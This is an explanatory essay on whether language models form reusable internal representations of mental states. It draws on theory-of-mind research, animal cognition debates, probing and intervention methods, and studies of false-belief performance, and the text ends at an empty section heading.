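# Do Language Models Form Reusable Representations of Mental States?

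## What is a social world model?

A social world model is a set of representations of mental states that a language model forms during training and reuses across different tasks. Researchers disagree about whether language models have one. Two short stories that Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) ran through language models in *On Emergent Social World Models* illustrate the disagreement.

In one story, Tom leaves his keys in the bowl by the door and goes for a run. While he is out, Mia moves them to a desk drawer. Tom will look in the bowl first, because he doesn't know that Mia moved them. In the other, Luca and Giulia are driving to a wedding and are stuck in traffic on the ring road. The GPS adds another hour to the journey. Luca sighs and says, "Great, we'll be early." He means that they will be late and that he is fed up about it.

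A person who gets both of these right has worked out something about another mind each time. A language model that gets both right may have used the same internal knowledge of minds in both cases. It may also have reached the two answers in unrelated ways, or in a way that has nothing to do with minds, and the answers alone don't show which.

### Theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to oneself and others and to reason with them. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the phrase in 1978, when they asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. *Systematic Review and Inventory of Theory of Mind Measures for Young Children* (Beaudoin, Leblanc and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes it from empathy, which is coming to feel another person's emotion, and from reading a situation. Someone who sees people dressed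 in black at a cemetery can conclude that they are sad without considering what each of them is thinking. Stories are full of such cues, so a language model may correctly answer a question about a character's feelings from the cues alone.

The best-known test of theory of mind is the false-belief task, in which someone has to say what a character thinks or will do after missing a change in the world, as in the example of Tom's keys. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner proposed the task in 1983. In its most famous version, the Sally-Anne task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and a child has to say where Sally will search. A child who simply reports where the marble is gets it wrong. Children usually start to succeed between the ages of three and five. Paul Bloom and Tim German argued in 2000 that the task requires other abilities besides theory of mind and tests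 only part of what theory of mind involves. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) notes that psychologists still use it widely.

Theory of mind includes many different abilities. Beaudoin and colleagues reviewed 830 studies and found 220 distinct measures for children under six. They sorted what these measures test into seven categories of ability, divided into 39 narrower ones, and called the scheme Abilities in Theory of Mind Space, or ATOMS.

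| Kind of ability | An example | Share of studies that tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Someone who missed a move still believes the object is in its old place | 75.5% |
| Emotions | People may hide what they feel | 23.9% |
| Desires | Two people can want different things | 21.4% |
| Knowledge | Someone who has not looked may not know | 19.6% |
| Percepts | Another person sees the scene from a different angle | 11.7% |
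| Intentions | The same action can come from different intentions | 4.3% |
| Mentalistic understanding of non-literal communication | Recognizing irony, lies, jokes and social gaffes | 3.6% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some studies tested several kinds. Beliefs have the largest share, and Tsvilodub and colleagues acknowledge that the theory-of-mind tests they used on language models also focus heavily on false beliefs. A good score on such tests is therefore evidence about only the beliefs row of the table. That row also includes nested beliefs, which are beliefs about other beliefs, such as "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is blue". Children get better at understanding nested beliefs between about five and six.

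Pragmatic reasoning is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. People use it to understand irony, hints and implicatures, which are things a speaker suggests without stating. If a host says that some of the guests have left, the listener concludes that some are still there. That conclusion is only safe if the host knows about all the guests, so even this simple inference involves a judgement about what the host knows. A tradition in philosophy and linguistics going back to Paul Grice treats understanding speakers in general as a matter of judging what is in their minds.

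Much or all of the last row of the ATOMS table could also be classed as pragmatic reasoning. Researchers can choose whether to count a test of irony as a test of theory of mind or of pragmatics, and a claim that the two abilities share something depends partly on that choice.

### Inside a language model

Developers first train a language model on a single task, predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's numerical parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Developers often train the resulting "base" model further, for instance to follow instructions, and many experiments include both kinds of model. Nobody writes a theory of mind into the program. As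 Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the internal workings of such networks, people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

Nearly all the models in question are transformers, which pass a text through a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers, that every layer reads from and adds to. This running vector is the residual stream. Because layers only add to it, its make-up at any depth is easy to write down, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) does:

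vector after layer 10 = starting vector + everything that layers 1 to 10 have added

Attention heads and feed-forward networks do the adding. Attention heads move information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. For example, when the model has to complete "Tom will first look for his keys in the", they can bring in the word "bowl" from many words earlier. Feed-forward networks work on each position separately. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the main model that Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) examine in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, has 1,920 attention heads, 40 in each of its 48 layers.

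A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a text. A unit is one coordinate of a layer's output vector, so each unit has an activation at every token. Tsvilodub and colleagues, for example, record every unit's activation at the last token before the model answers. When researchers claim that a model represents Tom's belief about his keys, they mean that something in these activations stands for that belief. This claim may be false even though the model answers "bowl".

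### From world models to social world models

*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) notes that the technical meaning of "world model" varies considerably between research communities. It treats the core of a world model as the ability to predict the next state of an environment from its present state and an action. A chess program that looks ahead has a world model in this sense, and so does a robot that can predict what happens when it pushes a cup.

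Researchers who look inside language models usually mean something more modest. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network on nothing but lists of moves from the board game Othello, and then searched its activations for the position on the board. The "world" was the board, which the network never saw. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, later turned this usage into a definition. Let *w* be a state of the world and *α*(*w*) the data that it gives rise to, such as a text. Let *f* be the first part of the network's computation, which turns the data into activations. The network contains a world model if there is a simple function *g* such that

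*g*(*f*(*α*(*w*))) = *φ*(*w*)

where *φ*(*w*) is a simplified picture of the world. Their illustration is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room, the data are camera images, and the simplified picture is the robot's place on a floor plan. If a simple calculation on the network's activations gives the right place on the plan, the network contains the plan. In practice the equation need only hold approximately. The network also need not be able to simulate what would happen if the robot turned left, since representing the present state is enough.

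Li and colleagues call a world model "emergent" if the network's output does not already contain it in some simple form. A network that labels product reviews as pleased or angry has to represent the reviewer's mood, so finding that representation would be unsurprising. Finding one in a network that only predicts the next letter of the review would be informative.

Tsvilodub and colleagues define social world models as "representations of mental states that are repurposed across tasks". A network that tracked reviewers' moods only to continue their reviews would represent a mental state, but it would not have a social world model because it would not reuse that representation for other tasks. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe a richer model that includes concepts of self and other, social commitments and nested beliefs. Evidence that a network meets the definition does not by itself show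 that it has this richer model.

To make the question testable, Tsvilodub and colleagues narrow it to two abilities, theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning, and consider two hypotheses. The functional integration hypothesis is that these abilities share internal mechanisms, at least in substantial part. The functional specialization hypothesis is that they rely on different mechanisms. Tsvilodub and colleagues compare models' scores on both kinds of task, then disable parts of the models to see which abilities suffer. They acknowledge that the dichotomy is a simplification, because full integration and full specialization are probably the ends of a continuum and neither ability has to be a single uniform thing.

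The hypotheses do not exactly match the definition. A model could use one representation of belief in stories about keys, in card games and in questions about who knows a secret, but handle irony by entirely separate means. Specialization would then be true, even though the model reused a representation of a mental state across quite different tasks. A more worrying possibility is that theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning share mechanisms that are not about mental states, such as whatever lets a model keep track of events in a long story. Integration would then be true, but the model might still have no social world model.

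### Social world models that engineers build

Some engineers use the same phrase for something they build around a language model. In *Social World Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) have one model parse a story into a structured record. For each moment, the record gives the state of the surroundings and each character's observations, actions and mental states. A model then receives both the story and the record and answers a question. For Tom's story, the entry for the crucial moment would put the keys in the drawer but leave this out of Tom's observations. For conversations and negotiations, Zhou and colleagues also have a model predict the next social state before an agent chooses its move.

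Anyone can read and check a record like this, which Zhou and colleagues consider an advantage over the numbers inside a network. But the record is text in the prompt, so if it improves the answers, that shows the model can use a written account of people's minds but doesn't show whether it forms one of its own.

Other authors have extended the term further. Jiang and Wang (2026), in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, apply it to the part of a system, such as a negotiation assistant, that predicts how the other person will respond to a proposed move. They cite both Zhou and colleagues and Tsvilodub and colleagues for the term, although the two groups study different things. *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for a system that predicts how public beliefs, as measured on a betting market, shift after events. None of this bears directly on whether training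 on text alone gives a model reusable representations of minds.

### Three explanations of the same answers

Tsvilodub and colleagues cautiously defend the view that a language model comes to represent what people believe, want and feel, and that it uses the same representations for Tom's keys and Luca's remark. Their view rests on a broader idea about world models, that a system cannot become highly proficient at language without representing the relevant parts of the process that generates language. Much of that process consists of people with beliefs, desires and feelings.

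A rival view attributes the success to domain-general machinery, which serves tasks about minds and unrelated tasks alike. Sahin and colleagues, who favour this view, use a story in which a photographer takes a picture of a food truck on Elm Avenue, and the owner then drives the truck to Juniper Lane. The photograph still shows the truck on Elm Avenue, so it is out of date in the same way as Tom's belief, although a photograph has no mind. A model may therefore handle both cases with the same general mechanism for detecting that a record no longer matches the world. Another candidate is entity tracking, which means keeping a record of each object's state as a text proceeds. Defenders of this view can accept that the model computes what Tom believes, but they doubt that the machinery is specifically about belief. Both sides can agree that the machinery is reused, since general machinery would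 be used even more widely than a social world model, but they disagree about what the reused part represents.

On the most deflationary view, models get the right answers by using patterns tied to particular tests. False-belief stories are common in training text, so a model might have memorized some of them or learned a template: someone puts an object down and leaves, someone else moves it, and the answer is the first place. For irony, the cue might be a cheerful word after a run of bad news. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe the general form of this position, that models match statistical patterns in word sequences and grasp nothing of what the words are about. They concede that it is the most parsimonious explanation but reject it as an account of everything that models do. This view also overlaps with the domain-general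 view, because a template loose enough to cover keys, hair colours and photographs is hardly specific to one test, and at some point the choice between calling it a template and calling it a general mechanism is arbitrary.

These explanations can all be partly true of one model. It might keep a general record of where objects are, combine that with something specific to beliefs, and use a memorized template when the story is familiar. Beckmann and Queloz think such mixtures are normal, with sophisticated mechanisms alongside crude ones in the same network. Li and colleagues likewise allow that a network may contain a world model and still make many of its predictions by rule of thumb. Tsvilodub and colleagues raise the possibility that humans, too, balance explicit reasoning about minds against shortcuts that take less effort.

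## What would show that a model represents mental states?

Psychologists faced this problem with animals long before it came up with language models. Chimpanzees often act as if they know what others can see. Researchers have argued for decades about whether chimpanzees do know this or only respond to cues such as the direction of another animal's head.

The dispute centres on an experiment from 2000, in which Brian Hare, Josep Call and colleagues put a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee on opposite sides of a room with two pieces of food. Both animals could see one piece, but an opaque barrier hid the other from the dominant, who would normally take whatever it could and punish a rival. Subordinates, who had a slight head start, tended to go for the hidden piece. They showed no such preference when the barrier was transparent, so they did not simply like food behind barriers. Hare and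 colleagues concluded that chimpanzees know what others can and cannot see. Sceptics replied that the subordinates' behaviour could be explained equally well by a rule about observable things, namely that dominants rarely go for food when something opaque stands between their eyes and the food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024) describes the resulting debate as an impasse, in which sceptics also found fault with experiments that other sceptics had proposed.

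### Counting links

The psychologist Andrew Whiten (1996) argues in *When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading?* that mind-reading must be a special kind of behaviour-reading, because people can only work out what someone else sees or thinks from that person's behaviour and surroundings. He proposes that mind-reading involves an intervening variable, a single inner state that many different cues can produce and that then guides many different responses.

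Suppose a story can use any of three cues to show that Tom missed his keys being moved from the bowl to the drawer: he was out running, he was asleep, or he had his back turned. The system must then answer three questions: where he will look first, what he will tell a visitor who needs the keys, and whether he will be surprised to find them in the drawer. A system with no representation of Tom's belief needs a rule from each cue to each answer, which makes 3 × 3 = 9 rules. A system that represents the belief needs a link from each cue to the state "Tom thinks the keys are in the bowl" and a link from that state to each answer, which makes 3 + 3 = 6 links. With *n* cues and *m* questions, the first system needs *n* × *m* rules and the second needs *n* + *m* links.

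| Kinds of question (three cues) | Links without a belief state | Links with one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 6 | 18 | 9 |

If a model has to answer only one kind of question about a character, representing the character's belief adds computation without an advantage. A high score on "where will he look?" is therefore weak evidence that the model represents beliefs, however many stories the test contains. Representing the belief helps only when the model reuses it for other tasks, and it helps more with each task added.

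The two systems also learn differently. If the system with a belief state learns a new cue, say that Tom was wearing a virtual-reality headset, it can answer all the questions at once. The other system has to learn a new rule for each question.

Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, tested nine ravens in roughly this way. Ravens hide food faster when another raven is watching. Each bird first learned that it could spot food in the next room through a peephole. Later it hid its own food while a loudspeaker in that room played raven sounds. When the peephole was open, the birds finished sooner and returned to improve their hiding places less often than when nobody could have seen them. They had learned about the peephole by looking through it, and they applied that knowledge when hiding food. As a group, though, they did not avoid the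 part of the room that was visible through the peephole.

The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, makes the argument more exact by counting adjustable parameters, the numbers that a hypothesis leaves for the data to settle. Take four of the food experiments by Hare and colleagues. If subordinates form beliefs about what the dominant saw, two numbers cover all four: the probability of taking the food when they believe the dominant saw it, and the probability when they believe it did not. Separate rules for opaque barriers, transparent barriers and the dominant's presence need two numbers each, so six in all. Sober then applies a standard statistical score, the Akaike Information Criterion:

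score = log(probability of the data under the best-fitting version) − number of parameters

The penalty for the separate rules is four points larger, so they score better only if they make the data more than *e*⁴, or about 55, times as probable.

The score estimates which hypothesis will predict new data better, and Sober says that a hypothesis known to be false can sometimes score better. Language models also have billions of parameters and enormous amounts of training text, so they may be able to learn the nine rules, or even thousands of rules, without a shared state. Counting links shows why a shared state would be useful to a model, but not that training produced one.

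### A variable about what?

Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk rejected the claim that mind-reading is simpler than behaviour-reading. They argued that it can only be more complicated, because a mind-reader must notice all the same cues as a behaviour-reader and then take an additional step. Fitzpatrick, in *The Primate Mindreading Controversy*, points out that the two sides mean different things by simplicity. Povinelli and Vonk want fewer kinds of representation, which favours behaviour-reading, whereas their opponents want fewer unrelated rules, which favours mind-reading.

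Derek Penn and Povinelli made a more damaging objection in 2007. They argued that chimpanzees may well have an intervening variable, but that it may be behavioural. An animal could group many situations under "direct line of gaze", a spatial relation between eyes and objects, without any notion of seeing. This hypothesis needs just as few links as the mental one.

Sober (2018), in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, looks for a test in situations that call for two responses. Suppose a chimpanzee can steal food through a clear tunnel or an opaque one, and through a noisy trapdoor or a quiet one. If a single belief about what the owner will notice guides both choices, animals that choose the opaque tunnel should be more likely to choose the quiet trapdoor. If separate rules guide the choices, then in a given situation one choice should not help predict the other. Andrews (2016), in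 *Snipping or Editing?*, replies that a chimpanzee might unite the two cases under the idea of detection, which need not be mental, since litmus paper detects acid. A correlation between the choices would then be evidence that they depend on a shared state, but not that the state is about minds.

Language models raise the same difficulty, because a model that used one mechanism for both Tom's keys and an outdated photograph would also have a shared state of some kind. Clatterbuck notes in *Using Causal Models to Think about Mindreading* that parsimony shows the advantages of intervening variables but doesn't provide a way to test for them. With a language model, unlike with an ape, researchers can record every activation and change any of them, so they can look for the variable directly.

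### Four criteria for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria for judging whether a model's internal state works like a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the beliefs a probe decodes are mostly true, at least for claims the model ought to know, such as "Paris is the capital of France". A probe can be accurate for the wrong reason. In earlier work the two philosophers examined probes that scored over 80% on common facts. The scores fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", which showed that the probes had not been detecting truth.

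Coherence means that the decoded beliefs fit together. If "Paris is in France" is decoded as true with high confidence, "Paris is not in France" should be decoded as false, and rephrasing either sentence should not change the result. Coherence alone is also too weak a test, because properties such as "most Westerners believe this" can be about as coherent as truth.

Uniformity means that the same decoding method works across topics. A probe that succeeded on the sizes of numbers but failed on the locations of cities would not meet this requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein call the requirement pragmatic, because a model might track truth in a piecemeal way that researchers could not easily decode.

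Use means that the model relies on the state to produce its output. In one example, a prompt describes someone who is leaving the house in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence of use.

All four criteria concern what the model itself represents as true. Tom's belief about his keys belongs to someone else and may be false, so each criterion needs an addition. A representation of his belief is accurate if it matches what Tom would think, given what he has seen. Testing this requires stories in which Tom is wrong, because when he is right, a probe could succeed by decoding where the keys actually are. Daniel Dennett, Jonathan Bennett and Gilbert Harman made the corresponding point about chimpanzees in 1978, which led to the false-belief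 task.

Coherence has to apply to each person separately, since Tom's belief that the keys are in the bowl doesn't contradict Mia's belief that they are in the drawer. The model must therefore keep track of which belief belongs to whom. Uniformity has to hold across characters, ways of acquiring a belief, and tasks. Reuse across tasks is what defines a social world model. Use has to be selective, so a change to Tom's belief should alter where the model predicts Tom will look, but not where it predicts Mia will look or where it places the keys.

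### A ladder of evidence

The dispute about animals and the criteria for belief together suggest five kinds of evidence, with the weakest at the top of this table.

| Evidence | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on new stories | The model cannot do the task | Almost any method, including a loose template |
| A probe decodes the belief | The activations lack the information | Whether the model uses it, and how much of the work the probe did |
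| Changing the representation changes the answer as predicted | The information is an idle by-product | Whether it serves only this one task |
| The same representation works in other tasks | The mechanism belongs to a single test | Whether it is about minds |
| Matched tasks without minds do not depend on it | General-purpose machinery explains the result | How rich a notion of belief it involves |

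The rows of the table are only roughly in order. A model may represent Tom's belief and still answer badly because the question has an odd format, so failure at the top does not invalidate success further down.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a network on lists of Othello moves, and it is the best-known precedent for the first three kinds of evidence. About one in ten thousand of its moves was illegal. To check that it had not memorized games, they trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and it still played legally after that opening. They then trained probes to decode the board from the network's activations. Linear probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong, while probes with an extra layer got under 2% wrong. Because a powerful probe can do part of the calculation itself, they also tested the larger probes on an untrained network,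 where the error was about 26%. Finally, they altered the activations until the probe decoded a different board, and the network mostly switched to moves that were legal on the new board, even when no real game could have reached it.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later found that linear probes work very well on the same kind of network with different labels. The network encodes squares as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, so the earlier failure was due to the researchers' choice of labels. Researchers could similarly miss a model's representation of a mental state if the model encoded "Tom is out of date" and they searched only for "bowl" and "drawer".

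### When a method finds too much

Researchers often use an interchange intervention to test whether a model has a variable for Tom's belief. They run the model on one story in which Tom thinks an object is in the bowl and another in which he thinks it is on the shelf. From the second run, they copy the part of the activations that they think holds the belief into the first run, then check whether the model's answer changes from "bowl" to "shelf". *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the theory behind this method. Under this theory, a simple algorithm describes a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

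The difficult part is matching the network to an algorithm. A belief is unlikely to be stored in just a few units, so researchers first transform the activations and then look for the belief in the result. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the transformation can be arbitrarily complicated. Roughly, different inputs produce different activations, so a flexible enough transformation can recognize the input and carry out the algorithm itself. Sutter and colleagues confirmed this in language models with random parameters, which had learned nothing. On sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary", their interventions changed the answer as predicted 100% of the time.

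Allowing only linear transformations avoids the problem. But there is good evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, and a linear method may miss it. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. They found that the transformation needed for a perfect score becomes simpler as the model is trained, which suggests that its complexity is worth reporting along with the score.

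Steele, Wen and Han (2026) apply these safeguards in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, which studies sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red". They allow only linear transformations, compare each effect with that of a randomly chosen part of the activations, and test on items kept out of the search. In otherwise ordinary runs, they also remove the parts they found, to check that the model depends on them. Finally, they look for effects that they did not train the method to produce. One such effect was that the part holding the colour Anna believed the cup to be also controlled answers about its real colour. The intervention on her belief had succeeded, but the part it changed was not specific to belief.

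Steering a model too strongly can disrupt it in ways that look like a changed belief. Ablating units that every task depends on will lower theory of mind scores along with all others. Both methods need comparisons with random changes of the same size.

### Other tasks and matched controls

A representation that passes these checks may still be useful for only one task. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn taxi routes through Manhattan. The models almost always proposed legal turns, and a probe could usually decode the current intersection. Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the models accepted the same continuations after two routes to the same intersection, and different continuations after routes to different intersections. The models often failed, and the street maps implied by their routes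 contained streets that don't exist. Many trips went wrong when the models were forced to take detours. An Othello network trained on random games did very well on these tests, while one trained on championship games did badly.

The first requirement restates Whiten's argument that many different inputs can lead to one state. A model should make the same predictions about Tom whether a story has him asleep or out running, as long as he ends up with the same belief. However, nobody can list every acceptable continuation of a story about people, so for these stories the tests can only be spot checks.

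In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a model that predicted the orbits of planets well. When they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, it did not apply Newton's law of gravity. In Othello, they found that models tended to treat different boards alike if the same next moves were legal. A language model could likewise represent only what it needs about Tom's mental state to predict the next few words. Decoding Tom's belief in one task would not reveal this, but asking the model to use that belief in a new task might.

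Matched controls address Penn and Povinelli's objection. Researchers write texts with the same structure as a false-belief story but no mind, such as one about an outdated photograph, and check whether the same parts of the model matter for both. The texts have to match closely, because a part that responded only to words like "thinks" and "knows" would otherwise look specific to minds. Differences in length or the number of events can mislead in the same way.

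Even a clean result leaves room for disagreement about what the model represents. *Minimal Theory of Mind* describes how someone could pass many false-belief tasks by tracking beliefs without representing them as beliefs. For example, a record of where Tom last encountered his keys would be enough to predict where he'll look for them. But if Tom admired an anonymous columnist and found his neighbour dull, without knowing that they were the same person, a record of whom he had encountered would not be enough to account for both attitudes. A model would also have to represent the different ways he thinks of her.

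## Why might learning to predict text produce representations of minds?

David stores some wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is gone, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. David comes home, and the story breaks off at "David thinks the wine is in the". The best next word is "garage". In a second version, David watches Marta move the wine before he goes out. The story breaks off at the same words, but the best next word is now "fridge".

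A model will predict stories like these better if it somehow registers what David knows, which is the basic reason to expect training on text to produce representations of mental states. The basic reason for doubt is that text contains only words, not the mental states of the people who wrote them.

### The argument from prediction

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, starts from how people come to write things. A writer has beliefs about the world and desires about how it should be, forms an intention to communicate something, and then writes:

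beliefs and desires → intention → text

A language model receives only the text, but the hidden steps behind it constrain what comes next, so a model that can infer them will predict better. Suppose a document begins by introducing the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Presumably very few people in the training text believe this, but to continue the document plausibly, a model needs some idea of what else a person who did would believe.

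The same applies to characters. Andreas gave a version of GPT-3 a story in which Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When Pat was a physicist, the model wrote that Pat correctly predicted they would fall at the same rate. When Pat was new to the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expected the bowling ball to land first, and explained why this was wrong.

Andreas claims that models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the writer and of people in the text, and that these representations then affect the models' predictions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made a stronger claim in a February 2026 blog post. Its example is a story in which a woman asks a friend for a job reference without knowing that he wants the job himself. Anthropic says that continuing the story "requires modeling the beliefs,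 intentions, and desires" of both characters. "Requires" is too strong, because a model could produce a passable continuation by following the usual course of the many stories about office rivalry. Andreas's claim is much easier to defend because it is limited to partial representations that models sometimes infer.

He illustrates it with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe the statements in set A, a third believe those in set B, and a third believe everything in both sets. Each author writes whole articles, and nothing in an article names its author. To see what a model gains by inferring the author, suppose the sets are equally large and do not overlap. A predictor that ignores authorship always gives the next statement a 50% chance of coming from set A. But if the first *k* statements all came from A, the author is either an A-believer, who was certain to produce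 such a run, or someone who believes everything, who had a (1/2)^*k* chance of producing it. The chance that the next statement also comes from A is therefore

(1 + (1/2)^(*k*+1)) / (1 + (1/2)^*k*)

This is 83% after one statement and 97% after four.

Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles. A linear probe on its activations at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When he started the network from its average activations on articles by A-believers, it wrote like an A-believer 89% of the time.

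So a network can learn to represent a hidden cause of its training text without anyone labelling that cause. But it may not represent the cause as a mind. If three machines had drawn the statements from three bags, the training data and the network would have been the same. Penn and Povinelli's objection about chimpanzees applies here too, because nothing shows that the intervening variable is mental.

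Andreas also discusses a less artificial case. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 units predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and fixing that unit at an extreme value controlled the tone of the reviews the network wrote. This is better evidence about real text, but a reviewer's mood affects much of a review's wording. David's false belief doesn't affect the wording in this way, so a model has to infer it from who was in the room.

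### The argument from compression

The argument from prediction explains why a network might represent beliefs, but not why it would reuse one representation for many tasks. Tsvilodub and colleagues argue that reuse could come from compression. A network has a limited number of parameters, so using one mechanism for several purposes leaves more parameters for everything else. People seem to use some of the same brain regions to reason about beliefs and to interpret speakers. If sharing is efficient for people, it may be efficient for networks too, although nothing in a network's architecture enforces it.

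Whiten's arithmetic supports the general idea, since a shared state needs fewer links once there are several cues and several questions. But pressure to compress favours whatever uses the least capacity overall. A single mechanism for outdated beliefs, photographs and maps would use less capacity than one mechanism for beliefs and another for photographs and maps. The compression argument therefore supports the domain-general view at least as well as it supports social world models.

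### The reply from word statistics

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, however much text it receives. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to evoke. On this definition, understanding a speaker means recovering the intent from the words, but text supplies only the words.

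In their thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict one person's replies and eventually takes that person's place. It handles small talk well. When the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus can only send the kind of compliment that followed similar messages in the past. When a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it can't give a useful answer.

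In 2019 Bender and Koller asked the language model GPT-2 a question similar to the bear example, and it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice. This improvement shows that it is risky to infer from the argument what a model will be unable to do. It does not by itself refute the argument, which covers only systems trained purely to predict text, whereas developers now train chatbots in other ways too.

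The argument has a bigger problem when applied to false beliefs. The octopus cannot connect the word "coconut" to coconuts, but it could still say where David thinks the wine is without knowing what wine is. It only has to relate "David" to "garage" and "fridge" in the right way, and the story contains all the information needed for that.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) challenges even the point about coconuts, because researchers can map representations of words learned from text onto representations learned from images. However, there are no pictures of beliefs to use in the same way.

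Bender and Koller's more relevant claim is that recovering people's intents from text alone is hopeless. They point out that children learn language by interacting with people who attend to the same things, and that Dutch-speaking children who watch German television do not pick up German. This is a fair point about how people learn, but people never observe beliefs directly either, and have to infer them from what others say and do. Text is poorer evidence than life, because a reader cannot question the people described and see how they react, but an enormous amount of text may still be enough for a model to learn to infer beliefs.

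A model may be able to predict much of a text without inferring anything about minds. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared the predictions of more than 1,400 saved copies of models with three simple measures: how common a word is, how often it follows the preceding few words, and how similar its meaning is to that of its context. Early in training, the measures together explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities models gave to words. The figure later fell, but after the first few steps of training it never dropped below half, even for the largest model, with 12 billion parameters.

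These measures cannot explain success on the David story, though. The longest sequences that Michaelov and colleagues counted were five words long, and the last four words before the blank are "wine is in the" in both versions of the story. Any measure that uses only those words will favour the same answer both times. To tell the versions apart, a model must use information from earlier in the story, which could be a record of what David saw or just a phrase like "while David is gone". The result is more useful as a reminder that training does little to reward belief tracking. Very few words in ordinary text depend on somebody's false belief, so a model could ignore such beliefs and still predict most text well.

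The two sides make different predictions. If models learn to track what people know because it improves prediction, they should get better at it with more capacity and training, and they should be able to do it for any character and wording. If they rely on word statistics, their answers should depend heavily on particular words, and they may get one question right but fail another that depends on the same facts.

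But neither argument establishes what a given model has learned. Training might not produce a representation of beliefs even if one would be useful. Andreas warns that systems left to discover hidden variables often find the wrong ones, and that his examples show only "narrow slices" useful for specific tasks. Word statistics help a great deal in predicting text, but a model may learn more than those statistics.

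### Forty-one models and 613 people

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Sean Trott and colleagues tested 41 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The David and Marta scenario is one of 12 in their materials, each with 16 versions, for a total of 192 passages. The versions differ in whether the character saw the move, whether the last sentence uses a verb like "thinks" or an action ("David goes to get the wine from the"), which location is mentioned first, and which is mentioned last. Because every passage mentions both locations twice and the last one mentioned varies, a model gains nothing by counting mentions or choosing the most recent one. Trott and colleagues checked which location each model gave a higher probability as the next word, and compared the results with the answers of 613 people, who each completed one passage.

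What the character had seen reliably affected the answers of 14 of the 41 models, always in the right direction. Average accuracy was 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best models, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, reached 74.5%, and people reached 82.7%. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of about eight percentage points. After accounting for size, neither the amount of training text nor further training to follow instructions had a reliable effect. Accuracy did not keep rising with size, however. Seven additional models, most with around 70 billion parameters, all responded to what the character had seen, but the best scored 73.4%.

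Trott and colleagues use the models to estimate how much a learner could get from language statistics alone. By this measure, language accounts for part of the human pattern, since the best model's preferences explained 26% of the variation in people's answers from passage to passage. But what the character had seen still helped to predict people's answers, whichever model's preferences the researchers controlled for. It also affected people more than it affected any of the 41 models.

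The verb "thinks", by contrast, made both models and people more likely to choose the object's original location, even when the character had watched the move. The effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the range for models. "Thinks" probably has this effect because speakers who agree with David tend to say that he "knows" where the wine is, so "thinks" hints that he is wrong. A model could learn this association from text without working out what anyone saw.

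Trott and colleagues left out the strongest proprietary models, and the ones they tested are small and old by the standards of late 2026. The gap they found between models and people doesn't rule out that a better model trained only on text could match people on these passages. Such a result would raise the estimate of how much can be learned from language statistics.

### What happens during training

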